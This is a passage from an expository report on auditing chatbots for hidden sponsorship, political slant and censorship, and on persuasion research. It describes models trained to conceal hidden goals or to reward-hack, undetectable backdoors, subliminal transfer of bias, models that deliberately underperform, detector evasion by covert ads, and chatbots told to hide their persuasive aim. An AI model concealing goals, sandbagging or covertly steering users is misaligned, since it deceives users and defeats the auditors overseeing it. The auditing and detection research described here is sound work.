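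The researchers could make that comparison because Llama is an open-weight model, which let them run the original themselves. For a closed model, the only reference is a set of answers collected earlier, from a version that may already have been influenced. The test also reacts to harmless changes, such as compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, and it can miss influence limited to one topic. If a host changed only its chatbot's advice on laptops, a test that used questions about history and cooking would find no difference.

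### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose an auditor does have a baseline, perhaps from before a suspected deal, when the chatbot recommended a laptop in 20% of its answers. The rate with the sponsor is 22%. Because a model's answers vary at random, the auditor needs enough of them to tell the two rates apart. A standard formula for the number of answers in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

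where p and q are the two rates. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. With p = 0.20 and q = 0.22, the term in square brackets is 0.3316 and (p − q)² is 0.0004, so n is about 6,500. The auditor needs about 13,000 answers in total.

| Rate without the sponsor | Rate with the sponsor | Answers needed in each group |
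|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | about 6,500 |
| 20% | 25% | about 1,100 |
| 20% | 30% | about 290 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |

An effect as large as the one in the book experiment could be detected from a few dozen answers, given a baseline to compare them with. Detecting a small effect takes thousands. In the same experiment, for example, 402 people were too few for Salvi and colleagues to distinguish the search engine's 22.4% from the 20% expected by chance.

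A difference of two percentage points is still worth paying for. If ten million people ask a chatbot about laptops, the sponsor gets 200,000 more recommendations.

Collecting 13,000 answers is feasible, since Lurie and colleagues collected almost ten times as many conversations. The auditor would have to collect them through the chatbot's own app or website, as they did, because access through the API may bypass the system prompt that steers the answers.

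Detection is harder if the auditor does not know which product to test. An auditor who checks 1,000 honest products with a 5% chance of a false alarm for each will wrongly accuse about 50 of them. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate by 1,000 removes most of these errors, but raises the number of answers needed in each group from about 6,500 to almost 20,000. A tip from an employee or a leaked contract that identified the product would save much of this work.

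At this scale, auditors also usually need another language model to classify the answers. *Just Ask for a Table* used three judges, whose results for the same replies differed by up to 24 points. Using the same judge for both groups removes part of the problem, because its errors will affect both, but even a small remaining error could obscure a two-point difference.

Language models are also poor substitutes for human readers, so an auditor who wants to know whether people would notice a promotion still has to ask people. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 18,576 human judgments of answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. They asked questions such as which version read more smoothly and which made the advertisement easier to notice, then put the same questions to eight leading models. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of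 their decisions when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

### Software that looks for advertisements

Programs that flag advertisements need only the text of a single answer, not a baseline or thousands of repetitions. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such programs, trained on a public collection of answers from Copilot, Perplexity and two other AI search services. Other researchers had used language models to insert advertisements into nearly half of these answers.

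Heineking and colleagues then acted as advertisers trying to avoid detection. They had language models rewrite the advertisements in four new styles, either overt or covert, and with either an emotional or a factual appeal. For the covert styles, they asked the models to hide the promotion as smoothly as possible. The covert, factual advertisements were generally the hardest to find, especially when newer models wrote them:

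| Detector | Familiar advertisements found | Covert, factual advertisements by newer models found |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labelling each word | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| BERT, labelling each word | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| MPNet, judging pairs of sentences | 92.6% | 59.2% |
| Random forest, judging from the words in a sentence | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The best detector, a small language model trained to mark which words belong to an advertisement, performed almost as well after the change of style. The random forest, which would run more easily on a phone or an old laptop, missed more than half of the covert advertisements.

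Detectors also raise false alarms, which matter more when advertisements are rare. The published results imply that the random forest flagged about 5% of the answers that had no advertisement. If a chatbot hid an advertisement in one of every hundred answers, then in 100,000 answers the random forest would find about 430 of the 1,000 advertisements and wrongly flag about 5,300 other answers. ModernBERT would find about 990 and wrongly flag about 220. If those rates held outside the laboratory, a browser extension based on ModernBERT would be useful.

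These results might not hold for real cases of influence, because all the advertisements were synthetic. Heineking and colleagues knew of no public collection of real advertisements that a language model had written into its answers. Each synthetic advertisement was also added to a finished answer and had to name the product. A chatbot could steer people without leaving an inserted sentence to find. It could put the sponsor's laptop first in a list it would have given anyway, attach an extra caveat to the competitor's, or advise people to buy a treadmill without naming a brand.

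Even a perfect detector of promotional language could not tell who, if anyone, had paid for it. An unsponsored chatbot that rates a laptop highly may praise it in the same words as a sponsored one. The detectors are therefore best suited to catching conventional undeclared advertisements, which a company might otherwise include in its answers regardless of labeling laws.

### Measuring political slant

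Political answers don't usually name a product, so researchers measure which way they lean. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, asked about 10,000 Americans to judge how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Participants, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers told a model to be neutral, participants saw less slant in its answers.

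This method measures perception, which depends on the readers as well as the answers. If a chatbot correctly reports that one candidate's tax plan would increase the deficit more, that candidate's supporters may call the answer slanted. Averaging over both parties helps, but the average reader's opinion does not measure accuracy.

AI companies have published their own tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from neutral to strongly partisan. A language model then graded the answers for faults such as presenting only one side or expressing a political opinion as the chatbot's own. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias. The 0.01% estimate covers all answers,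 most of which aren't about politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used pairs of requests from opposite political sides. One might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy, and the other for one in favour of the Republicans'. A model passes if it gives both the same quality of help, so each answer serves as a kind of baseline for the other. Using 1,350 pairs and its own model as the grader, Anthropic scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%, GPT-5 at 89% and Meta's open-weight Llama 4 at 66%. Newer models have since replaced these.

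Anthropic published Grok's high score in November 2025, a few months after Grok had looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. A broad test averages over many topics, so it reveals little about any one of them. A chatbot could treat both parties equally on 149 topics and favour one candidate's tax plan on the 150th, and its score would hardly change. The voter in the earlier example can use Anthropic's method on a small scale by asking the chatbot for the best case for each plan and comparing the two replies. But if one plan is better for middle-income families, equally enthusiastic replies would be misleading.

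A measured slant does not show that anybody intended it, let alone paid for it. Models learn from text that leans one way on many subjects, and the people who rate sample answers during fine-tuning have political views. The experiment with Chinese state media by Waight and colleagues suggests that a government can shift a model's answers through the training data without the developer's cooperation. A company may also change a model's slant on purpose to correct what it sees as a bias, as Meta said it was doing with Llama. Any of these could produce the same score as a secret agreement with a candidate.

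Timing would be better evidence. If a chatbot's answers about one candidate suddenly improved in the week its owner endorsed that candidate, while its answers about other politicians stayed the same, the change would be unlikely to be a coincidence. The owner might have ordered it, but the chatbot might instead have started to retrieve favourable articles that followed the endorsement. An auditor could repeat the questions with web search turned off, if the service allowed it. If the shift remained, the auditor could rule out new search results, but still could not tell from the answers who had changed the model or the prompt, or why.

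## What access to the weights reveals

An auditor who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a host's system prompt or filters. With web search turned off, any preference that remains must come from the weights. Published weights make it easier to run both black-box audits, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box audits, which also use its weights or internal calculations.

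### What an examiner can do with a downloaded model

A downloaded model does not change, so other researchers can download the same file and repeat an examiner's tests. They can confirm that the files match by comparing a short code computed from the contents, which would change if anyone altered a single weight. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI models. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version, and outsiders could no longer study the faulty one. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, because it published the weights. Casper and colleagues count this as a danger, since harmful models also stay in circulation, but it lets auditors keep testing the same model.

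An examiner with a local copy of the model can also question it privately, as many times as their hardware allows. A company that runs a chatbot sees which account sends each question, so it could give less slanted answers to a known auditor or block an account that asks about laptops 13,000 times. It can't do either to someone running a local copy, though the model itself may still behave differently when a question looks like a test.

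A local copy of a model gives users some controls that hosted services often withhold, such as writing the first few words of an answer and letting the model continue. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used this technique in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* to search for subjects that models refuse to discuss. At the time, Anthropic's API supported it, but the APIs for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not.

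If a developer has published two versions of a model, the examiner can put the same questions to both under identical conditions, including the same system prompt and software. If the older version then recommends a particular laptop in 20% of its answers and the newer one in 30%, the difference comes from the weights. It may still have an innocent cause, such as newer reviews in the training data. Casper and colleagues also describe statistical tests of whether two models share an ancestor, which help when someone releases a model without saying what they built it on.

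Finally, the examiner can look at the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes while it processes text. One common tool is a probe, a small program that searches the activations for a pattern. To build a probe for lying, a researcher can:

1. Attach the same statement to two instructions, one asking the model to be accurate and the other asking for false information.
2. Record the activations, h, in both cases, and repeat this for many statements.
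3. Find multipliers w and a constant b for which p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is close to 1 after the instruction to be false and close to 0 after the instruction to be accurate. Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its own multiplier and adding up the results.
4. Compute p for the answers under investigation.

A probe like this may miss steering that involves no falsehood, such as putting the sponsor's laptop first.

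### Censorship in the weights and in the service

Political censorship in Chinese models is a useful test of these methods because researchers did not have to plant the behaviour, and several of the models are available both as weights and as a service.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested for censorship from the outside by putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five others, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions and DeepSeek about 36%, while no model from outside China refused more than 3%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The gap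 narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or different training text cannot explain all of it. Pan and Xu stress that they have not proved that China's content rules caused the difference.

These results leave open whether the censorship is in the weights or in a filter on the developer's service. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found it in both. They collected 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek's R1 censored but that three other models treated as safe. R1 gave a stock answer to 97% of these, praising China or repeating the government's position, and refused the rest. Because this collection includes only questions that R1 censored, it does not show how often R1 censors, so the researchers wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics, even when people ran it privately, with no filter from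 DeepSeek.

Alibaba's QwQ-32B gave nearly the opposite result. It clearly refused only 13 of the same 10,030 questions when run from its weights, but was much stricter on the official chat website. The host must be adding something that causes the difference, though outsiders cannot see whether it is a filter, a hidden instruction or both. Without the weights, they would not have known that the model and the service behaved differently.

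The task and the language of the question also affect how much R1 censors. R1 showed no sign of censorship when Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects. When they translated their English questions, R1 censored more than 99% of them in Chinese but only 61% in Farsi. An auditor who tested only summaries, or only Farsi, would have found much less censorship.

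R1 also displays its reasoning before it answers, which gives another clue. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the reasoning with the final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. On nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more words relevant to the question than the answer did. In those cases, the model had evidently begun to address the subject before leaving it out of the answer.

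Censorship can affect people who have no interest in politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested eight Chinese models on company reports and recorded 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the drinks company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. According to the study, a refusal should not be attributed to a model alone, since an intermediary that passes questions to the model can hide the developer's filter. Testers therefore have to record which company's service handled each question.

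More recent models still censor, though unevenly. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published by the US standards agency NIST in December 2025, found that this open-weight model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, for example that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Ten of the models were almost as willing to help with these claims as with other political topics. Some of the larger gaps in willingness came from the companies providing the models, not the models themselves.

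In a tighter comparison, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked ten models for help with identical political activities and changed only the setting, which was China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China, and the gap appeared among open-weight models too. Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government peacefully. General caution would not produce this pattern. The experiment could not separate the effects of the weights from those of the service, but an auditor could apply its method to a local copy. In the tax example, the auditor would swap the two candidates' names and leave the rest of the question unchanged.

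### Do censored models know the answers?

A model may leave an event out of its answers because it never learned of it or because it suppresses what it learned. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used open weights to tell these apart. They wrote 90 questions on subjects such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, and listed more than 1,500 facts that a good set of answers would include. They then retrained a small Qwen3 model on unrelated examples of honesty. Over ten attempts at each question, the share of the facts that the model got right rose from 26% to 73%. The new examples contained none of those facts, so the model must have learned them before the retraining.

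Larger models gave similar results. DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B all scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty on these questions, and changes to the prompt alone raised their scores considerably. The researchers had deliberately made the test difficult by choosing questions that a Qwen3 model often answered falsely. No technique removed all the false answers.

Casademunt and colleagues also tested probes like the one described above. They compared the probes with asking the model to judge its own answer, which they presented as another model's work. The probe spotted false answers about as well as this method for the smaller Qwen3 model and less well for the larger one, but it used less compute.

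### What independent retraining changed

Perplexity's R1 1776 is the best-known attempt to remove R1's censorship. The company identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them and trained the model further. When Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to R1 1776, they found no censored answers.

Although R1 1776 did not refuse, its answers were often less accurate than the original R1's, according to two OpenAI models. Naseh and colleagues had these models compare R1 1776's answers to 600 of the questions with answers they had managed to get from the original. One model judged the original's answer more accurate in 58% of cases, and the other in 62.5%. R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. According to one of the judges, he was neither. Language models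 are imperfect judges of Chinese history, but the comparison is a reason to check a retrained model for accuracy as well as openness.

Rager and colleagues found that some of the censorship could come back when R1 1776 was compressed. The full version of the 70-billion-parameter model they examined stored each weight in 16 bits and discussed the Chinese political topics they tested. A version compressed to 8 bits per weight to save memory refused ten groups of these topics, including Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full version but was running the compressed one in its own service. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

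Perplexity had no apparent reason to censor these topics, so its mistake shows how easily a host can serve something different from what it tested. People who run models at home are especially likely to use compressed copies, because they fit on cheaper hardware. An audit of the full version may not apply to these copies.

Censorship can also disappear without any effort to remove it. Developers often train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, a process called distillation. DeepSeek's own six distilled versions of R1 censored at most 0.3% of the questions that R1 had censored. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a similar result for a current model. The company CTGT trained a model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence for them,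 while the new model answered that there was. CTGT, which sells distilled models, tested only this one pair and could not explain why the censorship had not carried over. Censorship did carry over when Naseh and colleagues included censored answers in the training data for a distilled model.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship is not permanent but cannot be removed cleanly. This is encouraging for users who distrust a developer, as long as someone has the money and expertise to retrain the model and someone else checks the result.

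### Looking for a goal that someone has hidden

Auditors of Chinese models know roughly which topics to test, but someone looking for a secret sponsor may not know the product, the industry or even whether a sponsor exists. Researchers study this harder problem with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden goal and others try to discover it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found it. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. This is encouraging for audits that use the weights, but only four teams took part, and the successful ones might have found the goal from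 the training data alone, which most open-weight releases do not include.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues ran a much larger test in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained 56 versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would rarely admit to. Some of these behaviours resemble steering, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, scepticism about laws regulating AI, and quiet self-promotion. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

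| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, including writing the system prompt | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper that starts the model's answers in many different ways | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

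The best tools did not use the model's internals. Tools that read or changed the activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on harder ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often followed false leads from these tools. For example, when the investigator pushed a model towards honesty, its answers often included confessions to faults it did not have.

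These results still support open weights. The most successful tools count as black-box methods because they use only text, but people using ChatGPT's app cannot write the beginning of its answers or switch off the chat format. An auditor with a downloaded model can do both. The weights may be more valuable for the control they give over the conversation than for the view they give of the model's interior.

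White-box tools helped in some cases. With chat alone, the investigator discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, it succeeded in 8. The tool had highlighted concepts related to government and regulation. But the investigator succeeded in 15 attempts with the helper that starts the model's answers. Another hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools exposed it, so they may also miss other influence aimed at a particular group of users.

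The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools. The average success rate also varied with how the researchers had trained the model under investigation, from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest. An auditor who finds nothing has therefore learned fairly little. *AuditBench* also mentions an auditing game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

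### Traces of fine-tuning

An auditor who has a model from before and after fine-tuning can look for what changed. The auditor runs the same texts through both versions and calculates the average difference in activations:

δ = average of [h_after(x) − h_before(x)],

where x is a text and h is the list of activations it produces. If the fine-tuning changed nothing, δ is zero. If the company trained the model on one narrow subject, δ may point towards that subject even when the texts have nothing to do with it.

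Sheshadri and colleagues describe research by Julian Minder and colleagues (2025), in which an AI agent used such comparisons to infer the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model. A start-up that fine-tuned a Qwen model to praise one brand of laptop might leave a trace of this kind. An auditor would need both the original and the altered weights to find it, and a company that wanted to hide the change would be unlikely to publish the altered ones.

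The finding also suggests that auditing games may be too easy. Their designers usually add a hidden behaviour through short, narrow training, which leaves a clear trace. A developer could instead build a preference for a product or party into a much broader training process, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour added this way may be harder to find.

### What an examiner can still miss

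Some hidden behaviour may be impossible to find even with every weight. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for certain backdoors. Their examples are mainly classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. They showed that any such model can have a backdoor that nobody could feasibly find by sending it inputs. For some simple types of network, even an examiner with all the weights and the training data could not tell whether there was a backdoor. The proofs rely on the assumption, shared by much of modern encryption, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

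The stronger proof covers networks in which a large share of the numbers are random and never change during training. Developers train every part of a language model, so the proof does not automatically apply to language models, though nobody has shown that they are immune. The result means that an audit that finds no backdoor can never guarantee that there is none. But a backdoor stays hidden only while its cue is absent. A sponsor who wants to influence millions of laptop buyers needs the model to favour the laptop in answers to ordinary questions, and an auditor can ask those questions too. Backdoors would suit someone who wanted to influence a few people on rare occasions.

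More parties may also handle an open-weight model. One company might train it, another fine-tune it, and a third compress and redistribute it. Casper and colleagues warn that any of them could introduce a backdoor, and that it may be hard to tell which one did. Albergotti reports that US officials fear Chinese models could contain backdoors that steal users' data, but that nobody has produced solid evidence of one.

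A bias can pass through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave one model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists contained nothing about animals. This happened when both models came from the same original model, but generally not otherwise. An auditor who finds no advertisements for a laptop in the training data therefore cannot rule out a bias towards that laptop. The auditor also needs to know whether another model wrote any of the data, and which one.

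Most developers do not publish that information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that weights alone do not give people enough access to study a model. Some projects publish more. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released its weights, data and training code.

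Auditors can use published training data to check whether their methods work. Rager and colleagues first tried their search for forbidden subjects on Tulu 3, whose developer had published the examples used to train it to refuse. The search found about 30 of the 36 topics in those examples, so the researchers knew roughly how much it missed. They had no such list when they applied the search to R1.

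Training data can also help to explain why a model behaves as it does. Rager and colleagues point out that their method cannot distinguish a refusal the developer intended from one the model picked up by accident. The same limit applies to a model's preference for a product, but the training data could help to trace that preference to genuine reviews, a manufacturer's campaign or examples the developer added.

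## The counter-argument that ideas compete on their own

If steering rarely changes what people buy or believe, it matters less that auditors can miss it. Defenders of today's chatbots can argue that people judge ideas and products on their merits, and that they draw on many sources, so no single chatbot decides what they think. They can also argue that closed chatbots already lose users to one another if their answers are biased, so open weights add little.

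Nobody prominent seems to have made all three claims about chatbots. Felix Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to have much effect on election results in the near future, though he worries that it will erode trust in institutions. Vargiu and Nai (2025) are more concerned in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, but note that voters also encounter many competing messages and can ignore sources they dislike. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) note in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that a company caught manipulating its users may lose them. None of these writers concludes that open weights add little, so that part of the argument is a reconstruction.

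### The marketplace of ideas

The belief that good ideas win in open competition is much older than chatbots. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued against silencing any opinion. A suppressed opinion may be true or partly true, he wrote, and even a false one forces people to remember why they believe the truth. But Mill didn't think that truth always wins, and he gave examples of persecution that had defeated it for centuries. He also thought people should hear an opponent's arguments from someone who believes them, not only from their own teachers. A voter who asks one chatbot for the best case for each tax plan gets every case from a single source instead of from the plans' supporters.

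The comparison with a market comes from Oliver Wendell Holmes, a US Supreme Court justice. In *Abrams v. United States* (1919), the court upheld the convictions of antiwar activists under the Espionage Act. Holmes dissented, writing that the best test of a thought's truth is its power to "get itself accepted in the competition of the market".

In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), the philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox examined whether economics supports the claim that people will hold more true beliefs if market forces alone regulate speech. They concluded that the claim fails, partly because its supporters misunderstand what competitive markets maximise. A perfectly competitive market efficiently supplies what customers want, and customers may want reassurance or entertainment more than accuracy. Real markets also have imperfections that make the outcome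 worse.

Goldman and Cox end by comparing a free market in speech with an adversarial system, such as a trial. A court's rules give each side a chance to speak and to answer the other. A chatbot's host has no obligation to give the maker of the cheaper laptop that chance.

Lawmakers already assume that competition does not reliably expose falsehoods about products. *The Worst Test of Truth*, an article in the *Tulane Law Review*, points to mail fraud and securities laws, which regulate information more strictly in markets than elsewhere because markets are bad at identifying the truth. These criticisms show that competition doesn't guarantee true beliefs, but experiments are needed to show whether a biased chatbot would change many people's minds.

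### Evidence that persuasion is weak

Political campaigns spend heavily on persuasion and seem to get little for it. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 field experiments in the United States and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Nine new experiments by Kalla and Broockman also found an average effect of zero.

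PoliSciData, a site for students of politics, summarises the exceptions. Campaigns did persuade people when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had worked hard to find persuadable voters. Contacting voters long before election day also had some effect when researchers measured opinions straight away, but this effect tended to fade.

The psychologist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most suppose, because they compare what they hear with what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. He concludes that propaganda works mainly on people who already agree with it. Mercier later joined Simon and the social scientist Sacha Altay in arguing that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown.

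Both of Mercier's safeguards are weaker in the student's case. The student has few beliefs about two unfamiliar laptops to check the chatbot's answer against, and cannot consider the motives of a hidden sponsor. The voter is better protected, at least when the candidates are well known. Kalla and Broockman's result also concerns general elections, in which most voters know the parties and hear from both. It is weaker evidence about an obscure tax proposal that a voter first hears about from a chatbot.

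### Experiments with chatbots

In experiments, chatbots have changed opinions more than most campaign material does. The largest experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*), had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The consent form said that participants might talk to an AI model, and the most persuasive instructions told the model not to reveal its goal.

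Hause Lin and colleagues published a similar experiment in *Nature* on the 2024 US presidential election. A chatbot argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump over three rounds of messages with each of 2,306 Americans. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to steering, reported in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They recruited 299 Democrats and Republicans and gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without mentioning that it might be biased. In one task, participants used it to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage. In another, they played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare.

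| Experiment | Did people know of the aim to persuade? | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | They were not told | 9.4 points out of 100 on average, and 15.9 with the most persuasive combinations | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month |
| Hause Lin and colleagues | Yes | 2 to 3 points out of 100 | About a third remained after a month |
| Fisher and colleagues | They were not told | Republicans using the liberal model cut public safety's share of the budget by 6.6 percentage points | Not measured |

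The topic probably explains some of the difference between the first two rows. Americans already had firm opinions of Harris and Trump. Vargiu and Nai report that the effect was more than ten points when Hause Lin and colleagues tested a chatbot's arguments about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This fits Mercier's theory, since most people had fewer beliefs about the measure to compare with the chatbot's arguments.

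Mercier's theory fits Fisher and colleagues' results less well. Democrats who used the conservative model moved 5.7 percentage points of the budget away from education and 5.5 towards veterans, although many Democrats would probably prefer the reverse. However, the participants were spending imaginary money and may have cared less about the result than a real mayor would.

These experiments give some support to the claim that people respond to merit. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies and found that offering facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

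But participants responded to claims they had no time to check. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims in each conversation when told to use information. Only 62% of its claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others. The models' persuasiveness did not come from false claims, since telling one model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. A sponsor could therefore gain much from a chatbot that presented many accurate facts, all favouring the same laptop.

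Chatbots also have an advantage over human opponents because they can supply more information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. If the better argument always won, the limit should have made less difference.

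The effects extend beyond answers on a questionnaire. In the same series of experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money to Save the Children.

### Paid conversations and ordinary use

Participants in most of these experiments had agreed to discuss a subject the researchers chose. Ordinary users choose their own subjects and rarely choose politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that politics makes up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, roughly as much as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations end in advice or a recommendation. Hackenburg, Tappin and their colleagues themselves doubted that people would hold long political discussions with a chatbot outside a study.

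Velez and colleagues built a chatbot with web search, voice input and other features of commercial services, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each user's view.

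The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's opinions normally vary. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

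Part of the gap arose because the message reached few people. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. But the message was also weak when it arrived. The average effect is

average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached.

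Being assigned to hidden persuasion raised the share of people who received an argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of assignment, 0.034, by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those reached, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded.

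This is the defender's best evidence. It suggests that a company could not change many votes by slipping political remarks into conversations about recipes and homework. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which they expected people to be easy to persuade, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive subjects. But they changed only the system prompt, and a company that trained its model to persuade, or controlled which sources it retrieved, might have a larger effect.

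The result does not settle the student's case or the voter's, because both ask about the subject that someone has paid to influence. The chatbot doesn't have to bring it up. Velez and colleagues tested this situation on a smaller scale before the main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

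That is about five times the effect of the hidden remarks about basic income, though the two tests used different subjects and questions. Such conversations may be rare in politics. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude during one week in September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. In shopping, by contrast, a sponsor needs to reach only the people who are already asking what to buy. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, everyone had come to choose a book, and hidden promotion nearly tripled the share who chose a sponsored one.

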